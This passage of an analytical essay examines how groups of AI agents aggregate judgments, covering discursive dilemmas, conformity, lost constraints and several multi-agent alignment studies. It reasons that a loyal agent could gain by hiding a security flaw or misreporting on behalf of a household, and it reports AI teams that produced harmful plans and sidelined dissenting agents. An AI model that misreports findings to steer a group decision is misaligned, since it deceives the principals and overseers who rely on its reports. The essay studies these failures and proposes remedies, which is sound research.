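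A rule can be non-manipulable in Dietrich and List's sense and still give loyal agents a reason to misreport. Suppose the company asks only whether the update is secure, each of three agents is right 80% of the time, and any agent can veto. An agent that finds a flaw knows that its veto matters only if the other two found none. Two findings against one make the update 80% likely to be secure, so an agent that wants the right decision should not report the flaw, at least if both kinds of error are equally bad. If all three reasoned like this, nobody would report a flaw and the votes would carry no information. Dietrich and List's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns agents that want the group to agree with them, whereas this agent wants the group to be right.

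There is still a case for voting on premises when voters behave strategically. De Clippel and Eliaz (2013), in *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, compare the two procedures for rational voters with a common interest. They find that premise-based voting makes better use of the voters' information in groups of any finite size, although the advantage is usually small in large groups.

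The calculation for B also leaves out the harm a false record can do. After B's lie, engineers may spend a week looking for a security flaw that B doesn't think exists, and another team may reuse code that B thinks is illegal. A company that relies on these entries would probably want honest reports even if they occasionally led to a bad release. It would do even better to let B say openly that the procedure is about to release an update that B thinks is unlawful.

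### When the agents serve different principals

The households' agents have a more durable reason to misreport. Suppose the renovation goes ahead if and only if majorities find that the building's rules allow it and that the wiring is safe. One household dreads the noise, but its agent believes both conditions hold. If the other two agents split on the wiring, this agent can stop the work by calling the wiring unsafe. Learning how the others voted gives it no reason to reconsider, because its household objects to the noise, not the wiring. A more accurate voting rule wouldn't help either, since the household wants the work stopped even if both conditions hold.

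In this case the agent's loyalty to its household gives it the incentive to misreport, and only the household's other concerns could outweigh that incentive. The household might refuse to lie to its neighbours, or might need them to believe its agent next time. If every household wants honesty, the agents could still change the result by misreporting, but they don't. The group cannot tell from the votes whether the agents are being honest, because a false "unsafe" looks the same as a sincere one. It could ask each agent to support its answer with evidence that the others can check. It could also let the households vote separately on whether they want the work, so that nobody has to present a dislike of noise as a finding about wiring.

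An agent must also be able to work out whether misreporting would help. For the premise-based procedure in general, deciding whether an agent can gain by misreporting is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This difficulty offers little protection on a short checklist, where B can see at once which answer to change.

Language models can find some lies that benefit them. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents stated their preferences and a rule matched them with partners. When the agents had full information and the rule was the Boston mechanism, which is known to reward misreporting, those that misreported got partners they liked better. Under a more complicated rule called EADA, misreports often backfired because the agents either misunderstood the rule or tried to be too clever. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi,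 Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the same ability in elections. A program works out every ballot a model could cast in each of 600 small elections and checks whether the model found one that beats an honest vote. The instructions call for a sincere, strategic, civic or expert approach, which would help to separate a model's ability to manipulate from its willingness. The paper reports baselines but no results for any model, and the test covers only preferences between candidates, so it would not measure lies about connected judgments like B's.

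## What experiments with AI groups show

The theory proves that consistent agents can reach contradictory majorities, but only experiments can establish how often groups of real models do so. Several recent studies report that groups of AI agents behaved worse than their members would have alone. Whether such a result supports the theory depends on what the group combined, what the researchers meant by "aligned", and whether the members kept their judgments throughout. A group can fail in at least three ways:

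- In an *aggregation paradox*, every agent's judgments are consistent and stay fixed. The contradiction, or the decision that nobody endorses, comes from the rule that combines them.
- In *conformity*, agents change their answers because of what the other agents answer.
- With a *lost constraint*, a requirement never reaches the agent whose work it should limit, or one agent raises it and the others ignore it.

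Any of these could lead the software company to release an unlawful update.

| Failure | How the update gets out | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation paradox | Majorities find it secure and lawful, and a program releases it although most agents oppose release | A different rule for combining the answers |
| Conformity | B drops its doubts about the law after seeing that A and C have none | Collecting the answers in private |
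| Lost constraint | The agent that writes the release program never learns that updates must be lawful | Giving every agent the full instructions |

The remedies are not interchangeable. A, B and C already had the full instructions and voted in private, and their majorities still conflicted.

### Teams that lose a constraint

*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams on the same 12 tasks. In ten of the tasks, a client asks a consultancy for a plan, and the most profitable plan would harm people. One client is a bank that wants to earn more from lending and has noticed that poorer borrowers pay the most in fees. In the other two tasks, the agents build software, either to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

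In the consultancy, agents with roles such as research director and cost analyst exchanged emails, and a communication director wrote the proposal. In the software team, a project manager divided the work among coding agents, who needed another agent's approval for each piece. The teams did not vote. For comparison, a single agent did the whole task. In the consultancy, it also received the list of roles and had to simulate the discussion.

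Shen and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, mainly used that company's Claude models, which Anthropic trains to follow a published set of principles. They defined misalignment as departure from what a single such agent does. The study measures whether a team behaves worse than one of its members would alone, not whether a principal would endorse each member's judgments. The teams served their clients' business goals better than single agents did, but followed the developer's ethical standards less closely.

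Seven language models graded the consultancy proposals for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on average. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals scored 6.86 on average. But when Shen and colleagues left out all refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points.

Human raters found a gap too. People recruited online rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams, and were told to judge what each plan would do, not how politely it was worded. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents 0.72 and teams 0.38, while the model graders gave them 0.85 and 0.42. Only one person rated each proposal and the raters were not ethicists, so their ratings are better evidence that the gap exists than of its exact size.

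The bank example shows how a team can lose an objection that some of its members raise. The single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed a fairer lending plan. The team recommended focusing on areas where households earn less than $45,000. Some of its agents had raised ethical concerns, but the final proposal reflected these only in a plan to document business reasons in case regulators asked. In some runs, agents refused to take part at all, and the others stopped emailing them. This in effect excluded the dissenters rather than outvoting them, so the agent that wrote the proposal heard mainly from those willing to help.

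In one run of the news task, the team's output contradicted itself. The team had to attract as many views as possible while keeping misinformation below 5% of the top 50 articles. One agent wrote documentation that listed reducing misinformation as a goal, while another wrote a program that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be misinformation. As a result, 88% of the recommended articles were misinformation. A single agent also missed the target, but with 20%.

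This resembles the company's record, in which "hold back" appears alongside "secure" and "lawful", but the cause is different. Shen and colleagues explain that neither agent saw the other's work, so neither could notice the conflict. Showing A, B and C the release rule again would change nothing, because they already followed it, but the news team might have avoided its error if one agent had compared the program with the instructions. Reviewers could have done this at the approval step, but they tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own.

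Reorganising the team did not solve the problem either. Shen and colleagues generated 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents each, arranged as hierarchies, as flat groups, around a central agent or at random. The agents' instructions affected the ethics scores more than the structure did. In the software tasks, teams of two, four and eight agents all scored lower than a single agent. Shen and colleagues leave other remedies, such as monitoring agents and rules for the whole organisation, to future work.

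The gap also depends heavily on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the difference in consultancy ethics scores fell from 0.483 to 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the difference in the sepsis task fell from 0.154 to 0.007, but the gap in the news task did not narrow significantly. Shen and colleagues suggest that extra safety training for tasks involving email may explain the improvement. Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps as large as those of Opus 4.1. With GPT-4.1, single agents scored as low as teams, and with GPT-5 mini, teams often failed at basic coordination, such as formatting emails correctly. All five models date from 2025, so the study is evidence that a team can behave worse than its members, but not that current teams usually do.

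### Groups that follow their majority

In the consultancy, objections disappeared because other agents ignored them, but agents can also give up their own objections. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studied this in groups of 50 agents running on the same model. Each agent supports one of two opposing positions, such as "pro-immigration" and "anti-immigration". At each step, the program picks one agent at random, shows it a list of the other agents' positions, and asks which position it wants to support. The agent does not see its own previous answer.

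If Nₐ agents support the first position and N_b the second, the balance of opinion is m = (Nₐ − N_b)/N, which runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues found that, for almost all models and topics, the probability that an agent chooses the first position closely follows the curve

P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}.

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures the model's own leaning. A positive h favours the first position.

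Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.2. In an evenly divided group, an agent picks the first position 69% of the time, so the group drifts towards it. But if 45 of the 50 agents already support the second position, m is −0.8 and the probability falls to about 8%. A few agents still switch to the first position, but others soon switch back, and the group settles with about 94% supporting the second position, which it would not have chosen from an even start. With these values, the group usually moves to the first position unless more than about 72% of agents start on the second.

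A group can stay opposed to its own leaning in this way only if β is greater than 1 and the leaning is weak enough, meaning that the size of h is below

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, the limit is about 0.27. If h were 0.3, the group would return to the first position even from near-unanimous opposition.

De Marzo and colleagues estimated β and h for nine models on 100 pairs of positions. Groups could stay opposed to their leaning on over 60% of the pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. To test the formula, they ran groups that started with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side, using 20 pairs for each model. The formula correctly predicted which pairs would keep groups on that side and which would see them return to their leaning. Gemma groups could remain in favour of "biological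 sex classification", although they chose "gender self-identification" when they started evenly split. They always returned to "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels". A temporary outside push can therefore have lasting effects on some topics.

The paper calls these groups misaligned only in the sense that they do not hold the position they would reach from an even start. Nobody checked whether a principal would endorse that position, and the pairs include cats versus dogs and pizza versus pasta. The design also encourages conformity, because the list of other agents' opinions is almost the only information an agent has. The agent receives no evidence, does not know its own earlier opinion, and may answer only with a position.

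The result cannot be a discursive dilemma, because each group considers only one question. The members of De Marzo and colleagues' groups also change their judgments, and by the end most of them support the group's position. In the discursive dilemma, A, B and C hold the same judgments after the vote as before it, and the conflict appears only when someone combines those judgments.

Conformity and the discursive dilemma could still combine. If A, B and C each adopted the majority answer on every question, all three would accept "secure", "lawful" and "hold back". The group would be unanimous, but every agent would now contradict itself. If B and C instead adopted A's whole judgment set, the group would be unanimous and consistent. An experiment on a single question cannot show which outcome is more likely.

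*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) reports that agents sometimes side with the majority in public while disagreeing in private. Discussion can beat a simple majority vote even when the majority starts out wrong, but the advantage shrinks when agents withhold their dissent. Instructions changed how often agents withheld it.

*Silent Dissent* (2026) looked for hidden disagreement in agents that had given in to a unanimous majority, using a tool that reads a model's internal activity. In three of four models, some of these agents still represented the premise behind their original answer. However, the premise also appeared when the researchers had hidden or removed the agent's earlier answer, so the model may have worked it out again from the question rather than suppressed an opinion. Strengthening the premise inside the model brought back the original answer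 only in the Qwen models.

Reading other agents' answers does not always do harm. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, an agent that consulted five honest peers before deciding was generally as accurate as one working alone, or slightly more so.

### One model trained on many consistent authors

The closest experimental match to the discursive dilemma is an older study of a single model. In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, Betz and Richardson (2022) tried to explain why language models contradict themselves. One model of the time, for instance, placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. They suggested that a model learns each sentence roughly in proportion to how often its training texts affirm it. Training would then work like a separate vote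 on each sentence, and could produce contradictions even if everyone who wrote those texts was consistent.

To test this, Betz and Richardson simulated 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author ranked some of 200 items, such as tennis players by height, and wrote short truthful texts in an artificial language, like "player 2 is taller than player 1". They trained a new model on each society's texts. They then hid the word for "taller" or "shorter" in a sentence and treated the probability the model gave each word as its degree of belief.

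When most authors had a view they could express on a sentence, the model's belief was close to the share of authors who agreed with it. The match was much worse when few authors had expressed a view. Some models violated up to one in five of the tested transitivity constraints (if x is taller than y and y is taller than z, then x is taller than z). Models also tended to violate more constraints when their authors' combined votes violated more, with a correlation of 0.54.

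This is an aggregation paradox in the sense used here, because the authors were consistent and never changed their views, and the contradictions came from combining their texts. The structure is Condorcet's cycle, as in the example of the hospital's three scanners.

However, the measure of inconsistency also counts cases in which majority answers would not conflict. It takes three statements that cannot all be true and counts a violation if the probabilities of the two least believed add up to more than 1. In Condorcet's cycle, each statement has two thirds of the votes, so the measure correctly counts a violation. But it also counts one when support is 40%, 70% and 90%, even though a majority would reject the first statement and accept the other two, which is consistent. The rate of contradictory majorities may therefore have been lower than one in five.

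As a remedy, Betz and Richardson had each model write texts that began from its strongest beliefs, then trained it on those texts. The models had learned to write in short chains of inference, so this training spread the consequences of some beliefs to others. In societies with 15 authors who disagreed widely and could express only some of their views, violations fell from about 15% to under 4%. Further training on the authors' original texts brought no comparable improvement.

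In terms of the impossibility theorems, this remedy gives up independence, because the model's belief in one sentence now depends on its beliefs in others. The resulting beliefs are more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate or more faithful to the authors. A follow-up, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (Betz and Richardson, 2023), found that similar training also brought models closer to obeying the laws of probability. Both studies used small models and artificial texts. Betz and Richardson left open how much of the inconsistency in models trained on ordinary language arises in this way.

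### When nobody specifies the rule

A summarising agent with no aggregation rule in its instructions effectively chooses one itself. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) studied this choice in a simpler setting, where one model recommended an option to two users who had each rated five options.

In one case, the users gave option C ratings of 1 and 9, and option D ratings of 4 and 4. Option C has the highest total, but option D has the highest minimum, so it leaves the less satisfied user better off. Du tested three models on 1,200 cases in which the option with the highest total differed from the one with the highest minimum. Half the cases used random ratings and half used real film ratings.

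When users did not specify who should choose the rule for combining the ratings, the models recommended a single option in 93% to 98% of cases, usually without asking which rule to use. The models always recommended a single option when users explicitly left the choice of rule to them. The table shows how often the recommended option had the highest total.

| Model | Random ratings, nothing specified | Random ratings, model chooses | Film ratings, nothing specified | Film ratings, model chooses |
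|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

When Du told the models which of the two rules to use, they applied it correctly in all 1,500 trials. Without that instruction, their recommendations depended on the model, the kind of ratings and the wording of the request. Repeating an identical request also changed the recommendation in 8% of cases for GPT, 20% for Claude and 10% for Qwen.

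The model behaved very differently in these cases when users said that it should not decide how to trade off their preferences. It almost never recommended an option, and instead explained which approach led to which option and asked the users to choose.

Du's study combines preferences, not judgments, and the two users' ratings cannot logically contradict each other. It shows that models make this kind of choice without being asked to, but it does not show whether models given the reports of A, B and C would release the update, hold it back, or point out the conflict.

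### Agreement on reasons and on policies

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026), a study of group deliberation, comes closer to examining the relation between premises and conclusions. It covers 1,980 runs with groups of five agents. The topics came from 12 citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public had discussed questions such as climate policy and health care. In two thirds of the runs, the agents discussed the topic for two rounds. In the rest, they only answered the survey twice, for comparison.

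The survey asks agents to rate a list of considerations, much like premises, and to rank several policies, much like conclusions. For each pair of agents, Flechtner calculates the rank correlation ρ between their ratings of the considerations (C) and between their rankings of the policies (P). The Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for human assemblies, is

DRI = 1 − (2/K) Σ |ρ(C) − ρ(P)|,

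where the sum runs over all K pairs. A high score means that agents who agree on the considerations also agree on the policies to about the same extent, and those who disagree on one disagree on the other.

Discussion improved this score by about 0.03 when the agents had detailed instructions on how to deliberate, compared with 0.10 in the human assemblies. The agents' average gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The score rose most on a practical question about a bridge and fell on some ethically contested topics. The agents were still about as respectful and as good at justifying their views as human participants, so a transcript that reads well is weak evidence that a group's reasons fit its conclusions.

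The index does not detect a discursive dilemma, because it is calculated from pairs of members and not from a group judgment. It can reach its maximum when the majorities contradict each other. Suppose three agents rank three policies as in Condorcet's cycle, and rate three considerations in the same rotating pattern. Every pair of agents then has a correlation of −0.5 on both lists, so the index is 1, even though the majority rankings of the policies form a cycle.

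Flechtner's measurements of diversity better indicate how often such conflicts would arise. The groups started with about a third of the diversity of the human assemblies, or about half when they mixed model families. Agents this similar should seldom split as A, B and C did, for the same reason that shared errors make contradictory majorities rarer.

Giving the agents different personalities changed this. In a pilot with 60 discussions, Flechtner used profiles based on the views of real assembly members, and the groups became more diverse than the human ones. Their score did not improve with discussion. The agents moved closer together on the considerations but not on the policies, while in the human assemblies agreement grew more on the policies. The pilot covered only three topics and two models, but it suggests that agents representing different people may keep their conclusions and adjust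 their reasons. Such a group could agree on every premise and still disagree about the conclusion.

### A direct test

A short literature search found no experiment that asked groups of language models connected questions and counted how often their majority answers contradicted each other, though one may exist. Most studies of voting among models cannot measure this because they use one question at a time. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, for example, defines its task as combining answers to a single question with one correct answer.

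Dietrich and List and others have proved that contradictions are possible, so an experiment would need to measure how common they are when agents have realistic evidence, and what happens to the decisions that depend on them. Software updates would be a suitable test case, because researchers can often check later records to see whether an old update had a security flaw or broke a rule.

The researchers could proceed as follows:

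1. Collect several hundred past updates, most of which met both conditions, since contradictions are most likely there. Divide the documents on each update among three agents, and give all three the release rule.
2. Ask each agent in private whether the update is secure, whether it is lawful, and whether to release it. Record all three answers before any agent sees another's.
3. Check that each agent's answers are consistent. Also ask human experts who read the same documents whether they would endorse the answers.
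4. Calculate the group's decision under several rules, including majority voting on every question, the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures, and a distance-based rule. The agents' answers stay the same, so any difference comes from the rule.
5. Give the three reports to a summarising agent, several times and in different orders, with no rule specified.

The main measurement would be the share of updates on which the majority answers conflict even though each of the three agents answered consistently. Counting only cases in which the experts also endorsed every answer would give the rate for agents that are aligned in the sense used here. A version with three or more conditions could also measure how often the premise-based procedure releases an update that every agent would hold back.

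The researchers should compare the observed rate with the rate expected if the agents judged independently, which they can calculate from how often each agent accepts both conditions, only the first or only the second. They should also measure accuracy on each question, to tell good judgment from shared mistakes.

The useful measurements for the summarising agent are how often it reports the conflict, which answer it overrules when it doesn't, and how often its decision changes between identical runs. The researchers could also connect two simple programs to the record, one that reads the answers on security and lawfulness and one that reads the answer on release, and count how often the programs take incompatible actions.

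Three variations would separate the paradox from the other failures. In the first, all agents receive all the documents, which shows how much disagreement comes from divided evidence. In the second, the agents see each other's answers, but no new evidence, and then answer again. Any systematic change beyond what repeated private runs produce is conformity. In the third, only one agent is told that updates must be lawful. Errors that appear in this version but disappear when every agent has the full instructions come from the constraint not reaching all the agents.

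If contradictions occur in about 10% of cases, 900 updates would be enough to estimate the rate to within two percentage points. The updates should be a fair sample of those that met both conditions, not ones chosen because their documents support different conclusions. Researchers can easily construct files that make three agents split like A, B and C. These are useful for testing the summarising agent, but they would not show how often the split occurs in practice.

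## What it can mean for a collective to be aligned

Alignment as defined so far is a property of single agents. It covers A, B and C one at a time, but the company acts on what the three decide together. A group of aligned agents can contradict itself, or release an update that none of them would release. There are at least six criteria one might use to call the group itself aligned:

- *Member alignment*: every agent in the group is aligned.
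- *Majority support*: most of the agents agree with each decision.
- *Consistency*: the group's decisions can all be right together.
- *Minimal support*: at least one agent agrees with each decision, so the group never decides something that all its members reject.
- *Authorisation*: the group follows a procedure that its principals approved.
- *Service*: the decisions serve the principals' aims, whoever endorses them.

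A "decision" here is any entry in the group's record, including a finding on a single condition, because other programs may act on it.

### The criteria applied to the release decisions

Member alignment holds by stipulation in all the company's examples. Authorisation depends on what the company approved, and service depends on whether the update really meets the conditions. The other three criteria depend only on the agents' judgments and the record. In the two-condition case, B thinks the update is unlawful, C thinks it is insecure, and only A would release it. In the three-check case, each agent thinks the update fails a different check, and all three oppose release.

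| Case | Procedure | Record | Majority support | Consistency | Minimal support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two conditions | Majority vote on every question | Both conditions met, hold back | yes | no | yes |
| Two conditions | Premise-based | Both conditions met, release | no | yes | yes |
| Two conditions | Conclusion-based | Hold back | yes | yes | yes |
| Three checks | Majority vote on every question | All checks passed, hold back | yes | no | yes |
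| Three checks | Premise-based | All checks passed, release | no | yes | no |
| Three checks | Conclusion-based | Hold back | yes | yes | yes |
| Three checks | A decides alone | Insecure, other checks passed, hold back | no | yes | yes |

The conclusion-based procedure does well because it makes only one decision, so there is no other decision for it to contradict. If the company also needs a recorded answer on each condition, it has to give up either majority support or consistency in cases like these. It can always get both consistency and minimal support by adopting a lead agent's own judgment set, but this ignores everyone else.

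The next table gives an example of each criterion failing while the others hold, with two exceptions. A decision that no agent supports also lacks majority support, and a contradictory record contains at least one false entry, so it cannot serve the company perfectly.

| Criterion that fails | Example | What no procedure can guarantee alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Member alignment | One agent votes "no" on everything without reading, but the other two correctly find the update insecure and unlawful | Service, because evidence can mislead aligned agents |
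| Majority support | The company releases an update that only A recommends, and it is in fact secure and lawful | Consistency, if the group must answer every question |
| Consistency | The group takes a majority vote on every question in the two-condition case | Majority support, if the group must answer every question |
| Minimal support | The company releases an update that no agent recommends, and it in fact passes all three checks | Always choosing the option most likely to be right |
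| Authorisation | A summarising agent invents its own rule and happens to reach a correct and unanimous verdict | Majority support and consistency together, if the group must answer every question |
| Service | All three agents trust the same forged security certificate and release an insecure update | No procedure can guarantee service even alone |

Member alignment is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good decisions. How much the remaining criteria matter depends on whether the agents share a principal.

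### One principal

When the agents serve one principal, their collective decision can be judged by a standard outside the group. The company wants to release updates that are secure and lawful, and an audit may later establish whether this one was. The agents' votes matter to the company only as evidence of that, so it has no other reason to care whether the majority got its way.

We can therefore extend the definition of an aligned agent and call a group aligned with its single principal if its decisions are those the principal would endorse given all the evidence its members hold. This is the service criterion, and under it we judge the decisions by the evidence available at the time, not by their results. If no agent could have spotted the forged certificate, the group that relied on it was unlucky but still aligned.

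Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, gives a reason to prefer this version. If any harmful result counts as proof of misalignment, every failure can be explained as misalignment, and the term no longer describes a testable property. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Its developers would reasonably have called it aligned. If transformers later did severe harm, the system would count as misaligned in retrospect under a standard based only on results. Courts avoid this kind of hindsight in negligence cases by judging an action on what people could have known beforehand.

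Under the extended definition, an aligned group may sometimes do what all its members oppose. In the three-check case, the update probably passes every check if the agents are accurate enough, as calculated earlier. A company that considered a bad release and a needless delay equally harmful would then endorse releasing the update, but it would endorse holding it back if the agents were less accurate. Minimal support would require holding it back in both situations.

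Consistency is also less directly connected to the company's aims than it first appears. In the two-condition case, under the earlier assumptions, each agent judges each condition correctly with probability r. Given the three agents' votes, each condition holds with probability r, and both hold with probability r². The table shows the expected number of wrong entries in each three-entry record.

| Record | Expected errors, r = 0.8 | Expected errors, r = 0.65 |
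|---|---|---|
| Secure, lawful, hold back (contradictory) | 1.04 | 1.12 |
| Secure, lawful, release | 0.76 | 1.28 |
| Secure, unlawful, hold back | 1.64 | 1.42 |
| Insecure, unlawful, hold back | 2.24 | 1.72 |

At r = 0.8, the premise-based record is consistent and the most accurate. At r = 0.65, the contradictory record has the fewest expected errors, even though it must contain at least one. Its entries say that the update is secure, that it is lawful, and that it is not both, and each is more likely true than false. The veto rule's record in the last row is consistent but much less accurate.

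For a single principal, incoherence is partly a problem of accuracy and partly a problem of how the answers are used. Someone who reads only the entry on lawfulness is best served by the most likely answer to that question, but a deployment program that combines two entries needs answers that are consistent with each other. The company could serve both by recording probabilities (here 0.65, 0.65 and 0.42) and making one separate decision about release.

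Authorisation adds less in this setting. If the company approves a poor procedure, its approval doesn't improve the resulting decisions. But it does mean the company knew which rule would determine them, which isn't true when a summarising agent chooses the rule on its own.

### Several principals

The three households have no shared owner who could endorse a decision based on everyone's evidence. Suppose they will renovate if and only if lower heating bills are worth six months of noise and the ground-floor flat's share of the costs is fair. The first household accepts both claims. The second thinks the lower bills are worth the noise but the flat's share is unfair. The third thinks the share is fair but the lower bills aren't worth the noise. Each household's agent reports its view faithfully.

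The premise-based procedure approves the work, which suits the first household. The conclusion-based procedure rejects it, which suits the other two. An audit could show which procedure had been more accurate about the software update, but inspecting the building won't show how much noise a warmer flat is worth to people who value quiet differently. So, at least in cases like this one, whoever picks the rule also picks which households get their way.

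The households also have to settle how much each vote counts. If four people live in the first flat and one in each of the others, one vote per resident gives the first household four votes out of six, enough to decide every question. If only owners may vote and the people in the first flat are tenants, they have no say.

AI developers who cannot agree on a moral theory sometimes propose to collect people's preferences and judgments and build the combined result into the machine. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that this "merely relocates" the moral choices, because someone still has to decide who has standing, how to represent and weigh what people report, and which procedure to apply.

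Their main example shows how much the outcome can depend on the procedure even when nobody disputes the inputs. A moderation system must decide whether to censor a news article's copy of "Napalm Girl", the Vietnam War photograph of a naked, burned child. One consideration favours censoring it, the protection of children, and one counts against, the loss of a historical document. Two considerations favour leaving it up, its public-domain status and its historical value, and one counts against, the child's exposure. If the system counts the considerations in favour of each option, leaving the photograph up wins by two to one. If it uses only the consideration it treats as most decisive for each option, both options are negative, so they tie. A rule that permits any option with two considerations in its favour allows only leaving the photograph up. Neither option is allowed if a single consideration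 against an option is enough to block it.

Baum and Slavkovik want designers to state their assumptions and keep the procedure open to challenge and revision, rather than stop aggregating. They also recommend leaving some questions out of the vote, following a condition that the economist Amartya Sen called liberalism, under which certain choices belong to particular individuals. For example, the neighbours' views are not needed when a phone filters pictures for its owner. In the building, each household could decide about its own rooms, and the agents would vote only on the shared walls, pipes and costs. That reduces the number of connected questions, but the households must still agree on which questions are private.

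Authorisation matters more with several principals than with one. A household that accepted the voting rule before knowing whom it would favour has a reason to accept a result it dislikes. However, the households may also disagree about the rule, and then they need another rule for choosing it. Großmann raises a similar objection to the philosophers Gabriel and Keeling's proposal to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process. He finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but points out that people then have to agree on what makes a process fair. A fair process therefore isn't a neutral starting point, though agreement on process may still be easier to reach than agreement on values. People who disagree about a renovation, for example, often do accept a building association's statutes.

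Some definitions try to cover everyone's interests directly. Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, propose "holistic alignment". An agent is holistically aligned if it coordinates with other agents on the task, preserves the balance and plurality of users' values and preferences, and ensures humanity's well-being. In their example, agents for a charity, two governments and a logistics company must deliver medical aid after an earthquake. The charity wants aid to go where the need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens served first, and the company wants to keep costs down.

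Since no plan will satisfy everyone, Carichon and colleagues suggest looking among *Pareto-optimal* plans, where no change can help one party without making another worse off. This requirement rules out wasteful plans but few others. If the two governments each want as many as possible of 100 crates, every way of dividing all 100 between them is Pareto-optimal, including giving one country nothing. They therefore call for well-defined measures for choosing among such plans, and those measures have to include the judgment about fairness that the definition left open.

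The case for minimal support is also stronger here, because the households, like Nehring's two investors, are deciding about their own money. The exception is when their decision rests on a factual mistake, such as a shared belief that the wiring is sound, and even then it is better to tell them about the mistake.

### When a group counts as an agent

Much of this assumes that the group is only a device for combining its members' judgments. List and Pettit argue that a consistent group can be more than that. In *Group agency and supervenience* (2006), they accept that a group's judgments *supervene* on its members' judgments, meaning that the group's judgments cannot differ unless some member's judgments differ. But they argue that a rational group's judgment on a proposition cannot in general be a function of the members' judgments on that proposition alone. It has to depend on the members'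 whole sets of judgments, which List and Pettit call "setwise" rather than "proposition by proposition" dependence.

The premise-based procedure illustrates the difference. In the two-condition case, only A favours release, yet the company releases the update. Now suppose B and C each reject both conditions while A still accepts both. Again only A favours release, but a majority now rejects each condition, so the company holds the update back. Someone who knew only each agent's view on release could not tell the two situations apart, but could predict the record in either if given all three judgment sets and the rule.

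List and Pettit's argument depends on the impossibility theorems. Once a group gives up independence to stay consistent, it can hold judgments that few or none of its members hold, as the company does when it approves an update that all three agents oppose. It can then keep those judgments, draw conclusions from them and act on them. List and Pettit don't find this mysterious, because the members' contributions still determine everything the group thinks.

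Whether it makes the group an agent "over and above" its members is disputed. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that List and Pettit draw an invalid inference in their later book *Group Agency*. A group may believe what few of its members believe, and its beliefs may depend on members' views of other propositions, but it does not follow that facts about the group are hard to reduce to facts about individuals or to predict from them. The company's case partly supports this criticism, because a table with 64 rows, one for each profile, would always give the premise-based record, and someone could write that table without mentioning a group mind.

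Moen's *Redundant Group Agency* raises a different problem, caused by strategic misreporting. When B calls the update insecure to stop its release, the group records a belief that B doesn't hold and that may well be false. Moen argues that treating such a group as an agent doesn't help explain or predict its behaviour, because doing so requires looking at what individual members are trying to achieve. Misreporting may be less of a worry with aligned agents that share one principal than with households' agents, though even loyal agents sometimes have a reason to lie.

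Prediction is something one can measure. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, count a group as an agent to the extent that treating it as one rational, goal-directed decision-maker predicts what it does. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country voted on how much to pollute, and each citizen's satisfaction depended on the country's own pollution, q, and the world total, Q:

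U = aq − bq² − dQ².

They then reduced citizens' taste for pollution (a), as taxes or campaigns might. They tried to predict the new pollution levels with a simpler model, which treated each country as a single agent with a formula of the same shape, and compared it with a baseline that predicted no change. The table gives the average error, summed over the countries.

| Voting mechanism | Error of the single-agent model | Error of the baseline |
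|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, which charges voters for their effect on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator, which lets one citizen drawn by lot decide | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The countries behaved almost like single agents under the first two mechanisms but not under the random dictator, even though every choice there came from one citizen with clear preferences. The same should hold for a panel of AI agents that picks one member at random to decide each case. Each of its records would be consistent, but its decisions over many cases would not follow one recognisable policy.

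The simulation concerned a single quantity in each country, so it did not test connected judgments like the company's. But it does show that the voting rule can determine whether a group acts as an agent, which matters for alignment. Jørgensen and colleagues worry that several simple AI systems could inadvertently form a collective agent whose goals differ from those of every member. Checking each member separately would not reveal such goals.

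### Who answers for a decision no member endorsed

Suppose the company releases the update that all three agents opposed in their reports, and the update leaks customers' data. The program that released it applied the company's rule correctly.

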